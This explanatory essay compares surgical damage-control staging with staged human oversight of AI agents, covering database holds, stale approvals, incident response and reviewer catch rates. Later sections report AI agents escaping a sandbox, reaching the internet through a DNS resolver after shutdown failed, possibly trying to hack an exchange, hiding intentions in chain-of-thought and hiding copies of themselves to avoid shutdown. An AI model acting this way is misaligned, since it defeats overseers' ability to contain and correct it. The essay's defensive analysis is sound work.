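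Patients do worse when surgeons can't close their abdomens. *Factors affecting primary fascial closure of the open abdomen* (Goussous, Kim and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 173 patients with emergencies other than injuries. *Factors influencing the fascial closure rate after open abdomen treatment* (Willms, Schwab and colleagues, 2020) used a European registry, and *Comparison of Outcomes between Early Fascial Closure and Delayed Abdominal Closure* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2014) pooled 32 studies.

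| Study | Patients | Deaths, closed / not closed | Fistula, closed / not closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goussous and colleagues | 173 | 21% / 25% | 4% / 11% |
| Willms and colleagues | 510 | 14.1% / 23% | 5.5% / 17.6% |
| Chen and colleagues (closed early / late) | 3,125 | 12.3% / 24.8% | – |

In the first of these studies, 14 percent of the patients with a closed abdomen had an abscess, compared with 33 percent of the others. Failure to close the abdomen may cause some of these complications, but an abscess or a badly swollen bowel can also prevent a surgeon from closing it. According to the pooled analysis, patients who have early closure tend to be healthier, so the gap in deaths probably exaggerates the benefit of closing.

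Surgeons nevertheless work to fairly firm limits. In *Contemporary management of the open abdomen*, Kňazovický, Kováč and colleagues (2026) recommend reopening every 24 to 48 hours and closing within 5 to 7 days if possible, though they describe the evidence as mostly observational. Sava and colleagues advise surgeons to stop trying to close the abdomen if they have made no progress after about 7 to 10 days, because further attempts can injure the bowel. Surgeons then cover the gap in another way and usually accept a hernia, which they can repair much later.

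### Reviewing on a schedule or when the patient's condition changes

After an operation for severe abdominal infection, surgeons can't be sure they have removed all of it. The Dutch trial mentioned earlier, *Comparison of on-demand vs planned relaparotomy strategy in patients with severe peritonitis* (van Ruler, Mahler and colleagues), compared two ways of dealing with this in 232 patients at seven hospitals. In one group, surgeons reopened the abdomen roughly every other day until they found no more infection. In the other, they reopened it only if the patient deteriorated or failed to improve.

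| Outcome | Planned | Only when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious illness from the infection within a year | 65% | 57% |
| Death within a year | 36% | 29% |
| At least one further operation | 94% | 42% |
| First further operation found no infection | 66% | 31% |
| Average stay in intensive care | 18 days | 12 days |

Neither of the first two differences was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 20 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 4 or 5 more if surgeons operate only when needed, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest harm.

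Combining the middle rows shows that surgeons found infection at the first further operation in about 32 percent of all patients in the planned group (34 percent of the 94 percent who had that operation) and about 29 percent of all patients in the other group. Surgeons who waited for a reason to reopen therefore found nearly as many continuing infections while reopening fewer than half as many patients.

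*Costs of relaparotomy on-demand versus planned relaparotomy in patients with severe peritonitis* (Opmeer, Boer and colleagues, 2010) also counted travel and lost work, which changed the 23 percent saving in direct medical costs to a 21 percent saving overall, or about €17,700 per patient. The operations accounted for only about €2,000 of that saving, and shorter stays in intensive care for more than €10,000.

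Van Ruler and Boermeester (2016) write in *Surgical treatment of secondary peritonitis* that the approach is safe only with intensive monitoring, round-the-clock access to tests and a fresh decision about surgery every 24 hours. Doctors therefore cannot safely save money by checking less often. In effect, they schedule the checks and use the results to decide whether to operate.

The signs surgeons check are far from perfect, and van Ruler and Boermeester say the decision to reopen still rests on subjective judgement. They developed a scoring tool, and in a test on 69 patients its "low risk" rating was right 89 percent of the time, so about one low rating in nine missed a continuing infection. That is a good reason to repeat the assessment every 12 to 24 hours, as they suggest.

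The trial suggests that an agent should often run checks that take little effort, and interrupt the overseer only when a result could change the plan. The comparison is weak in several places. Opening an abdomen harms the patient, while reading a database normally doesn't change it, so the agent has less reason to limit its checks. An infected patient also tends to develop a fever or failing organs, but a genuine order that the agent has mistaken for a duplicate produces no warning signs, so the agent has to look for it.

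Person, Dorfman and colleagues (2009) point out in *Abbreviated emergency laparotomy in the non-trauma setting* that the trial also excluded patients whose surgeons had left packs or stapled bowel inside them. Those patients need a second operation even if they seem well. Somebody has to remove the shop's block on writes, just as a surgeon has to remove a pack, so the hold needs a deadline as well as a condition for finishing.

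### Whether software recovers during a pause

A patient's body helps with its own recovery. Once staff have restored blood flow, the liver clears lactic acid and makes new clotting factors. Blocking writes to a database, by contrast, only stops its condition from getting worse.

Some parts of a software system recover without help. An overloaded server works through its backlog, a copy that has fallen behind the main database catches up, and late payment records arrive. An operator can measure all of these and set a target for each, as a doctor does for a patient's temperature.

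Other things get worse during a pause. Unprocessed orders pile up, old backups pass their deletion date and login sessions expire. Software often recovers less during a pause than a patient does, so there is less to offset this deterioration.

### Deciding in advance how the hold will end

The surgical evidence suggests a procedure for agents, but this is an inference by comparison, and nobody appears to have tested it. Before the hold begins, or as soon as the first stage has stopped the harm, the operator decides five things. In the shop example, the agent has found 4,000 apparent duplicates, but the payment company's records confirm only 3,100, leaving 900 in dispute.

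| What to fix | In the order database |
|---|---|
| The question | Which of the 900 disputed rows are genuine repeat orders, and which program wrote the duplicates? |
| The read-only checks | Compare the rows with payment records, ask customer service about the rest, and try the deletion on the copy |
| The condition for finishing | The faulty program is off, staff have classified every disputed row, and the repaired copy matches the payment records |
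| The latest time | Four hours after the block begins |
| The person who decides | The overseer, or a named deputy |

The agent should ask a question whose answer could change what it does. "Is the database healthy?" is too vague, because the agent couldn't use the answer to decide whether to delete a row or keep it. Checks on the shop's live data should be read-only so that a mistaken check can't add to the damage. The agent can try the deletion on the copy, but if staff are also relying on that copy to restore the data, it should use a second one.

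The condition for finishing has to be one that staff can check in the time available. They could not inspect all 3,100 undisputed rows by hand, but they could take a random sample. If 300 sampled rows are all duplicates, genuine orders probably make up less than 1 percent of the total. That could still mean about 30 customers losing their orders, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether that risk is acceptable.

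Four hours is well short of the 7.5 hours at which the planned hold would no longer be worthwhile. The overseer must decide what to do when the four hours are up, but the agent shouldn't delete the rows just because time has run out. The overseer might extend the hold for a stated reason, for example if staff need another half hour for the last 50 rows.

The agent also has an option comparable to accepting a hernia. Once the faulty program is off, the agent could delete the 3,100 confirmed duplicates, mark the 900 disputed rows so that the warehouse doesn't ship them, and let the shop reopen. Staff could then contact the affected customers over the next few days. Some genuine orders would arrive late, but the shop would avoid most of the cost of a longer closure without deleting any disputed rows.

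### Approvals that go out of date

Even a careful hold can end in a mistake if the agent acts on information that has changed since the overseer approved the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent nine credits and has room for one more purchase under its spending limit. While a person reviews one agent's purchase, a second agent makes another. If the reviewer then approves the first purchase based on the old figures, spending reaches 11 credits and exceeds the limit, although each purchase was acceptable when checked.

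*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a working agent system. One session reads a protected file and asks for permission to overwrite it. While that request waits, a second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. The first approval then comes through. The software confirms who is asking, which file and operation the approval covers, and that the permission hasn't changed. It doesn't check whether the file has changed, so the first session overwrites the newer version. This was a single completed run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

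Broader tests suggest that agents often risk acting on information that has changed since they read it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, something the agent had read could change before it relied on that information. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten agents that operate web browsers, and all ten acted on out-of-date pages in at least one kind of test. In one case, the user wants a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding.

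Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between the agent's check and its action. A four-hour hold is more than 8,000 times as long. Staging gives people time to find mistakes, but it also leaves more time for conditions to change after the check.

The remedy is to check again at the moment of action. Jiang and colleagues' software monitors the web page while the agent is thinking and cancels the action if anything relevant changes, which reduces the gap to around a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong combined the check and the action into a single tool, which cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Their automatic detection of vulnerable pairs of steps caught at most a quarter of them, so an operator would do better to require a fresh check before every irreversible call than to rely on software to identify the dangerous ones.

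Some systems build this into the approval. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval works once and applies only to the state the approver saw. If a manager approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer permits the payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each authorisation carry an expiry time and a version number, which the software compares with current records just before the action takes effect. Cordon runs checks for a similar purpose before it releases a message.

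This protection still seems rare. Ding and colleagues found that almost no agent memory system checks whether the permission behind a record is still current before other agents can use it. As with MemTX and Cordon, such a check may also do worse in tests run by the developers of a competing system. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) mentions a test in which one group designed the attacks and compared its own system with its version of a commit-time check called CommitGuard. The CommitGuard version had 44.5 percent invalid commits, while the group's own system had none.

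A check so strict that any change to the database cancelled the approval could make the hold endless in a busy shop. *Matoi* (2026) studies when software can safely reuse earlier evidence about an action's consequences and when it has to repeat the analysis. Its example is a customer support action that keeps the same name after an update but now also exports data, so the old approval shouldn't cover it. But the overseer shouldn't have to approve the deletion again because a customer changed the delivery address on an unrelated order.

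Checking again doesn't help when the delay makes the action impossible. Jiang and colleagues include tasks with one-time login codes, which can expire while the agent is thinking. The agent may then request another code and be too slow again. It should finish the slow thinking before it requests the code.

### Finishing the database repair

Suppose the shop's staff finish their checks after three and a half hours. They find that 360 of the 900 disputed rows are genuine orders and 540 are duplicates, so the overseer approves the deletion of 3,640 rows. The approval lists every row with its version number and payment status. It can be used only once and expires after 30 minutes.

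Just before deleting anything, the agent requests the payment records again. The block on writes has frozen the shop's database but not the payment company's, which now shows separate payments for 12 of the 3,640 orders. The software therefore rejects the approval. The overseer, who needs to review only those 12, removes them from the list and approves the other 3,628.

The database then checks each row's version and deletes the rows in a single transaction. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* points out that if the comparison and the write are separate, another change can happen between them. If an administrator with special access has corrected one of the rows, or the number deleted is not 3,628, the database undoes the whole deletion and the agent reports to the overseer.

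The agent could still miss a payment that arrives in the last fraction of a second, because the payment company's records are outside the transaction. The agent can request those records again after the deletion and restore any affected order from the copy before the warehouse resumes work.

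## How human overseers stage their own decisions

In the order database example, the overseer approved a list of rows and the agent deleted them. Overseers also make larger decisions themselves, such as whether to stop training a model that has misbehaved or when to release a new one to the public. People who respond to computer break-ins have long experience in sequencing decisions like these.

### Contain, find the cause, remove it, restore

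The US standards institute, NIST, publishes official guidance on responding to such incidents. The current edition is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Simplified, its order compares with surgery like this:

| Step | Computer break-in | Order database | Injured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Isolate the infected machines | Block writes | Pack the liver, tie off the bowel |
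| Find the cause | Work out what happened and which flaw let the intruder in | Identify the faulty program | Usually visible once the abdomen is open |
| Remove the cause | Delete the malware, disable stolen accounts, fix the flaw | Turn the program off and correct it | Mostly done in the first operation |
| Restore | Rebuild from checked backups, then monitor | Delete the duplicates and reopen | Repair the organs and close |

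In practice the steps overlap. Investigators start work at once, and staff may begin restoring one system while still dealing with another. But removing the cause comes after containment, and Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to fix the root cause before putting a restored system back into use. They also recommend checking backups for corruption or signs of the intruder before relying on them.

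The main difference from surgery is in the holding period. Someone who isolates an infected computer may not yet know how the intruder got in or which other machines are affected, and uses that time to find out, as the shop's overseer does. Unlike an injury, an intruder can also look for a way around the containment.

Stopping the search too early is dangerous. If staff examine only the machines they already know about, the intruder may carry on elsewhere indefinitely. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery usually took a day or two when NIST wrote the previous edition in 2012, but now often takes weeks or months.

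Some organisations deliberately delay containment, steering the intruder into an isolated environment and watching to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may gain more access or break into other systems in the meantime, and advise consulting the legal department first. The shop would be making a similar choice if it left the faulty program running to identify it. In terms of the decision rule, waiting lowers the chance of a mistaken repair but lets the harm grow.

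The guidance also suggests classifying containment measures by how long they should last. For example, staff might have to remove an emergency workaround within hours and a temporary fix within two weeks, while a third measure could be permanent. The shop's list of temporary measures does something similar. This is all expert advice, and experts could be wrong about it, as they were about opening every artery in cardiogenic shock.

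### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI twice stopped work on its most capable models in 2026. In July, thousands of its agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and announced tighter security on 18 August.

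Under the August rules, monitoring software was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the run immediately, according to Fortune (2026). This is a trigger in the surgical sense, because staff had to stop unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

The rules failed about a month later. On 20 September, an agent doing an information-search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The agent used it to send queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an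 AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours. Under the August rules, staff should have paused it within about an hour of detection.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads some of its safety preparations, wrote that all inference (running a model to produce output) had stopped for these models. OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards, before resuming. Work resumed on 1 October.

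These conditions were better than a fixed date, and the second was especially important. Closing the DNS route would prevent the same escape from happening again, but an agent might find another route that nobody had thought of. The August improvements had already proved insufficient.

OpenAI went on changing its procedures during and after the pause:

- On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration.
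- By 23 October, it had decided to end internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports.
- OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, model output stops too.

Cutting off internet access would not have been enough in September, because that agent wasn't supposed to have any. OpenAI also has to find any routes out that it has overlooked. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's strongest models now continually test its containment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

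Control Room addresses the failed shutdown more directly, but the 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job. If staff first spend an hour arguing over an alert, the agent has an hour and 35 seconds before the job stops.

It is too early to say whether the new arrangements work. Few people outside the company can check them, and the full extent of the September problem was unclear at the time. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. OpenAI also set the conditions for ending its pause and judged whether it had met them, although the pause was delaying its own work.

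### Releasing a model to a few people first

Developers also stage the release of new models. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company let some staff use it under monitoring. This limited use revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

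Here the limited first stage produced the information. The model would presumably have passed the old tests again, however long OpenAI waited. Fisher and Hanemann's oil company had the same problem, because it couldn't learn about the oil without drilling.

Anthropic staged an external release. In April 2026, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public release was therefore narrower than opening the first model to everyone would have been.

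Whether the restriction was necessary depends on how dangerous the model was and what the delay achieved. A delay is most useful to organisations that already know of weaknesses in their software and need time to fix them. It protects much less once other developers have similar models.

Anthropic waited about two months. To judge whether that was too long or too short, we would need to know how many serious flaws the selected organisations fixed in that time, and what other users lost by waiting.

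### When control may be lost altogether

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for incidents in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Responders first determine whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If control can be regained, they contain the threat, neutralise it, and then begin recovery. If it can't, no response plan would help, so the only useful work is done before the incident.

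That work aims to move scenarios from the impossible group to the costly one. For example, robots' hardware could require regular authorisation from computers under human control. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. This is the same kind of preparation as backing up data before deleting it.

Among recoverable incidents, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from deliberate resistance:

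| | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Trading agents react to one another too fast for people to intervene | A system hides copies of itself to avoid shutdown |
| First response | Automatic circuit-breaker | Deliberate escalation, authorised at each step |
| Restart | Quickly, after investigation | Only once people have verified that the threat is gone |

Stock exchanges use circuit-breakers to halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading passes a safe limit. Gruetzemacher wants disconnection to be the default if a circuit-breaker fails. OpenAI describes Control Room as working this way.

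The proposal also has three classes of containment. The mildest affects at most one data centre, the next restricts networks or computing more widely, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity. Gruetzemacher suggests using each class only when the expected harm is roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. The most severe measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so they need very strong evidence and the highest political authority.

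His strongest argument is for neutralising the threat before relaxing containment. Suppose a system has hidden copies of itself on people's devices, and a program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are restoring the networks, the program could restart the system. People would then face the same incident again, from a system that had learned from its first failure.

The plan's main weakness is that it leaves out detection and verification, an omission Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Overseers need detection to tell an accident from an adversary, and verification to decide when an escalation can end. Without them, the plan covers how to begin a hold but not how to recognise when it is safe to end. It also barely covers international coordination, which a system spread across several countries would require. Nobody has tested the plan, and it is better as a guide to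 preparation than as instructions for an emergency.

### Who may start a hold and who may end it

Gruetzemacher allows software to take some first actions automatically, and so do Nelson and colleagues, whose examples are quarantining malware and moving an infected machine to an isolated network. They add that people should be able to choose containment measures manually. Automation makes sense here because the harm grows while someone looks for the right person to ask.

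Ending a hold is different. If an agent blocks writes unnecessarily, the shop loses about $10,000 an hour until somebody notices. If it wrongly decides that the database is ready and deletes genuine orders, the shop may lose $1,000,000. An agent should therefore have more freedom to start a hold than to end one. For the order database, a reasonable division of authority would be:

| Decision | Who may take it |
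|---|---|
| Block writes to the affected tables and copy them | The agent or a fixed rule, with an immediate alert to the overseer |
| Run read-only checks | The agent |
| Shut down the whole shop or cut off other systems | The overseer |
| Extend the hold | The overseer or a named deputy |
| Delete the rows | The agent, after the overseer approves the exact list |
| Lift the block | The overseer, after a check that does not depend on the agent |
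| Change the logs, the monitoring or this table | Nobody involved in the repair |

This division is an inference from incident response and the earlier sections, and no experiment has tested it. It works only if the overseer is available. An agent that wrongly blocks writes at two in the morning will cost the shop $70,000 if nobody looks until nine. The operator should either pay someone to be on call or limit what the agent can block at night.

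The person who approves the final action may also be under pressure to finish. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends the safeguards a powerful model needs before deployment. Company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This separates the people who assess the risk from those who decide, but they all belong to the same company. The shop has a small version of this problem if its sales manager, who wants to reopen, also decides whether the repair is sound.

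### How many mistakes a reviewer has to catch

Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer notices bad requests. Neither approval study described earlier establishes how often reviewers do. Zhou and colleagues reported how quickly their 48 users finished tasks and which arrangement they preferred. In the Cordon tests, approvals added about 12 seconds per task, but this does not show whether a reviewer would have stopped a harmful one.

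The decision rule shows how good the reviewer needs to be. Suppose again that the agent has a 10 percent chance of deleting genuine orders, at a cost of $1,000,000, and that the four-hour hold costs $45,000. A reviewer who caught every mistake would save the shop an average of $100,000, and one who caught half would save $50,000, only $5,000 more than the hold costs. If the reviewer caught fewer than 45 percent of mistakes, the shop would do better without the hold. If the agent's chance of error were only 4 percent, even a perfect reviewer would save an average of just $40,000, less than the hold costs.

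An operator can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting wrong requests among the real ones and using software to block the planted ones even if the reviewer approves them. If a reviewer caught 15 out of 20, the true rate would probably be between 51 and 91 percent, which is above the break-even point. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because a request to delete the entire database is much easier to catch than a list of 3,640 rows that includes 12 paid orders.

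The operator should also count how many sound requests the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every mistake. The operator should test what the reviewer sees, too, since a person who reads only the agent's summary can't notice a paid order that the summary omits. Catch rates may fall as requests pile up, so a test run when few requests are waiting could overstate how many mistakes the reviewer usually catches.

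### Why the agent cannot declare the system ready

Surgical staging assumes that the surgeon's judgement is sound while the patient is unstable. The patient's low blood pressure doesn't affect the surgeon's reasoning, and the patient can't fake a normal temperature. An AI agent, however, may be deciding how to repair damage that it caused. Its beliefs about the database may be wrong, as with the Gemini agent that looked for files where it thought it had put them. In rarer and more serious cases, its aims may conflict with the overseer's.

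Asking the agent whether it has finished is therefore a weak check. Suppose that 10 percent of repairs are bad, and that the agent declares 95 percent of sound repairs and 90 percent of bad ones ready. When the agent declares a repair ready, the chance that it is bad falls only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. If an independent test passes 95 percent of sound repairs but only 20 percent of bad ones, a pass lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent.

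Reading the agent's reasoning only partly solves the problem. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they act, and OpenAI's monitoring has relied partly on it. Fortune reports that research by Anthropic and others has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. That may make the text more informative, but an overseer still can't treat it as independent evidence.

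If an AI agent may be working against its overseer, a period of quiet isn't good evidence that it is safe. A patient who stays stable for a day in intensive care is probably recovering, but Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system might avoid attention while people grew more tempted to restore its access. Waiting longer without a better test could then give the overseer false confidence.

Most faulty repairs will be ordinary mistakes, and the agent's account can still help the overseer find them. The overseer can check the agent's log to see which tables it changed and in what order. But the log should be stored where the agent can't alter it, and Nelson and colleagues likewise recommend protecting the integrity of incident records. A second model can help read the log, although it may miss the same problems as the first, especially if both come from the same developer.

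Before lifting the block in the shop, the overseer should get the payment records from the payment company, not from the agent's summary. A program that the agent can't modify can compare those records with the repaired database. Someone who didn't work on the repair should then pick a few dozen of the deleted rows and check whether they were duplicates.

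## Overuse, unfinished repairs and other ways staging fails

An overseer can find out whether one repair was sound by checking a few dozen deleted rows. The shop's managers would have to review many repairs to learn whether their agents pause too often, or whether the pauses help. Trauma surgeons began reviewing their own operations this way when some of them suspected they were leaving too many abdomens open.

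### Hospitals that tried to stage less

From November 2013 to October 2015, before running the pilot trial, the Houston surgeons reviewed their own use of damage control. The Hospitalist's *Damage control laparotomy rates fell after QI project* reports that they staged 39 percent of emergency abdominal operations before the project. The rate fell to 23 percent during the project and then to 17 or 18 percent, depending on the account. Deaths and complications did not change significantly.

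In the first year, surgeons filled in a report card after every damage control operation. In the second, they met every month or two to discuss the cases. Newswise's *Project on improving lifesaving care for emergency trauma patients* (2018) reports that the group could see how often each surgeon used damage control. Colleagues voted on whether each patient could safely have had a full repair, and the operating surgeon received the result. The surgeons gave the same reasons for staging as before, but were more selective in acting on each one.

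According to MDedge's *It may be time to rethink damage-control laparotomy*, the project avoided 68 damage control operations. If staging would have saved one in 20 of those patients, the project led to three or four extra deaths, too few to stand out among roughly 425 operations. The review can therefore rule out a large increase in deaths, but not one this small.

Surgeons in Arizona had earlier reduced their use of damage control more sharply. Higa, Friese and colleagues (2010), in *Damage control laparotomy: A vital tool once overused*, report that the share of patients who had damage control fell from 36.3 percent in 2006 to 8.8 percent in 2008. The death rate among all patients who needed abdominal surgery fell from 21.9 to 12.9 percent.

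Less staging can't easily explain an improvement that large. At the 2006 rates, about 62 of the 170 patients in 2008 would have had damage control and 37 would have died. Instead, 15 had it and 22 died. For the change in staging to account for all 15 fewer deaths, damage control would have had to kill about a third of the 47 patients who avoided it, and they were presumably less badly injured than the 15 who still had it. Better resuscitation is a likelier cause of much of the improvement. *Improving mortality in trauma laparotomy* (2017) links a switch from salt solution to blood products with both better outcomes and less use of damage control.

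*Better understanding the utilization of damage control laparotomy* (2019) reports that six large American trauma centres tried to cut their rates of damage control laparotomy in 2016 using only audit and feedback, and failed. Surgeons staged 209 of 872 emergency operations, or 24 percent, which was no improvement on the previous two years. Houston had also shared each surgeon's rate with the group, which may explain why its project succeeded. The six centres may also have had less to cut, since their rates were already close to the one Houston reached during its project.

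Their review did identify which reasons for staging colleagues disagreed about:

| Reason for staging | Cases in which most colleagues judged it appropriate |
|---|---|
| Packing to control bleeding | 103 of 115 (90%) |
| Unstable circulation | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Planned second look | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| All staged operations | 162 of 209 (78%) |

Half of the patients surgeons left open for a planned second look probably didn't need one. If surgeons had closed all 47 disputed patients at the first operation, the centres' rate of leaving patients open would have been about 19 percent. But the voters judged in retrospect and may have known things the operating surgeon did not.

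*Effect of damage control laparotomy on major abdominal complications* (2019) compares 39 of the disputed patients with 39 similar ones who had a full repair. Major abdominal complications affected 21 percent of the staged patients and 31 percent of the others, a difference of four people. The relative risk estimated with a statistical model was 0.99, with a range from 0.60 to 1.54. Patients who had a full repair probably left intensive care and the hospital sooner. The analysis excluded anyone who died within five days, so it can't show whether staging prevented early deaths.

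### Hospitals that staged more

American surgeons staged 10 percent of abdominal operations in 2021, up from 6 percent in 2017, according to *After 4,000 damage-control surgeries* (Khurshid, Castillo-Diaz and colleagues, 2025), which covers 4,034 damage control patients at 82 trauma centres. Centres that staged a larger share had more major complications and longer hospital stays, although their patients' injuries were about as severe as those at other centres.

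The study covers only patients who had damage control, so it can't show how they would have done with a full repair, even though its results look like evidence of overuse. If the centres with high rates were using damage control on healthier patients who didn't need it, those patients should have had fewer complications on average. Something else about the centres, such as the quality of intensive care or how carefully staff recorded complications, probably explains part of the difference.

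Littlefield, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Increased use of damage control laparotomy*, found a similar rise in staging during emergency bowel surgery. The odds that a surgeon would stage increased by 7 percent a year between 2014 and 2020, or by about half over the period. Mortality did not change, even though more patients were in septic shock before surgery. Staging may have helped, or other improvements in care may have masked some harm from staging.

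None of these studies assigned patients at random, so they can't prove that staging less is safe or that staging more is harmful. *Damage control laparotomy utilization rates are highly variable* (2017) also found similar mortality at hospitals with very different staging rates, but that doesn't settle either question. In the Houston and six-centre reviews, colleagues voted only on cases that a surgeon had staged, so they could identify patients who hadn't needed a second operation but not those who had needed one and never got it.

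### Five failures in AI work

An organisation that stages its agents' decisions can fail in similar ways. The table lists five failures and, for each, what an operator would see in the records and a likely correction.

| Failure | How it shows | What may correct it |
|---|---|---|
| People approve requests without reading them | Nearly every request passes, often within seconds | Fewer requests, each stating the effect of the action |
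| Temporary fixes stay in place | Items on the list are past their removal date | A named owner, a deadline and an alert |
| Agents stop when they should act | Reviewers almost never change the proposed action | Giving the agent measured accuracy and the costs of asking and of error |
| Harm grows during the pause | Requests queue up and losses rise | A safe way to wait, and enough reviewers for a bad day |
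| Reversible steps add up to an irreversible result | Every step passed its check, but the outcome breaks a rule | Checking the combined effect before each step |

The evidence is strongest for the first of these and thin for several of the others.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

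The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, a reviewer in the shop example has to catch 45 percent of the agent's mistakes before a four-hour hold is worth its cost. If the reviewer caught 13.6 percent, the hold would save the shop an average of $13,600 and cost it $45,000.

Smaller studies describe the same habit. In a pre-screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a person who approves "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script contains.

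Asking about more actions can make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In the model, safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to the reviewer. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by flooding the reviewer with requests before sending a harmful one. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, but Anthropic's figures show how the effect could arise.

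Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and ten are dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 200, and catches 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first 50 and 5 percent after that, the reviewer will stop about 0.8 of the ten on average. If software sends only the 20 riskiest actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer will stop about 1.4 on average but still miss most of them.

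People seem to resist larger proposals more. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, so an operator might ask for one decision on a whole repair instead of 40 on its steps. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or unwanted, and the same users might not notice a dangerous step in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action. That would at least direct attention to the few actions that most need it.

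Anthropic replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the classifier. This comparison may be affected by confounding by indication, because users chose the mode themselves and cautious users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic itself still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice seems at odds with the 13.6 percent figure,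 unless people read such requests much more carefully than the testers did.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automated systems also weakens the skills that overseers need. If they are right, a reviewer could come to miss more wrong requests over months as well as within a session. An operator who plants wrong requests to test a reviewer should therefore keep doing so after the reviewer passes the first test.

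### Temporary fixes that become permanent

A surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient will probably find out when the patient falls ill, but a forgotten workaround in software may cause no trouble for a year, and by then the person who added it may have left.

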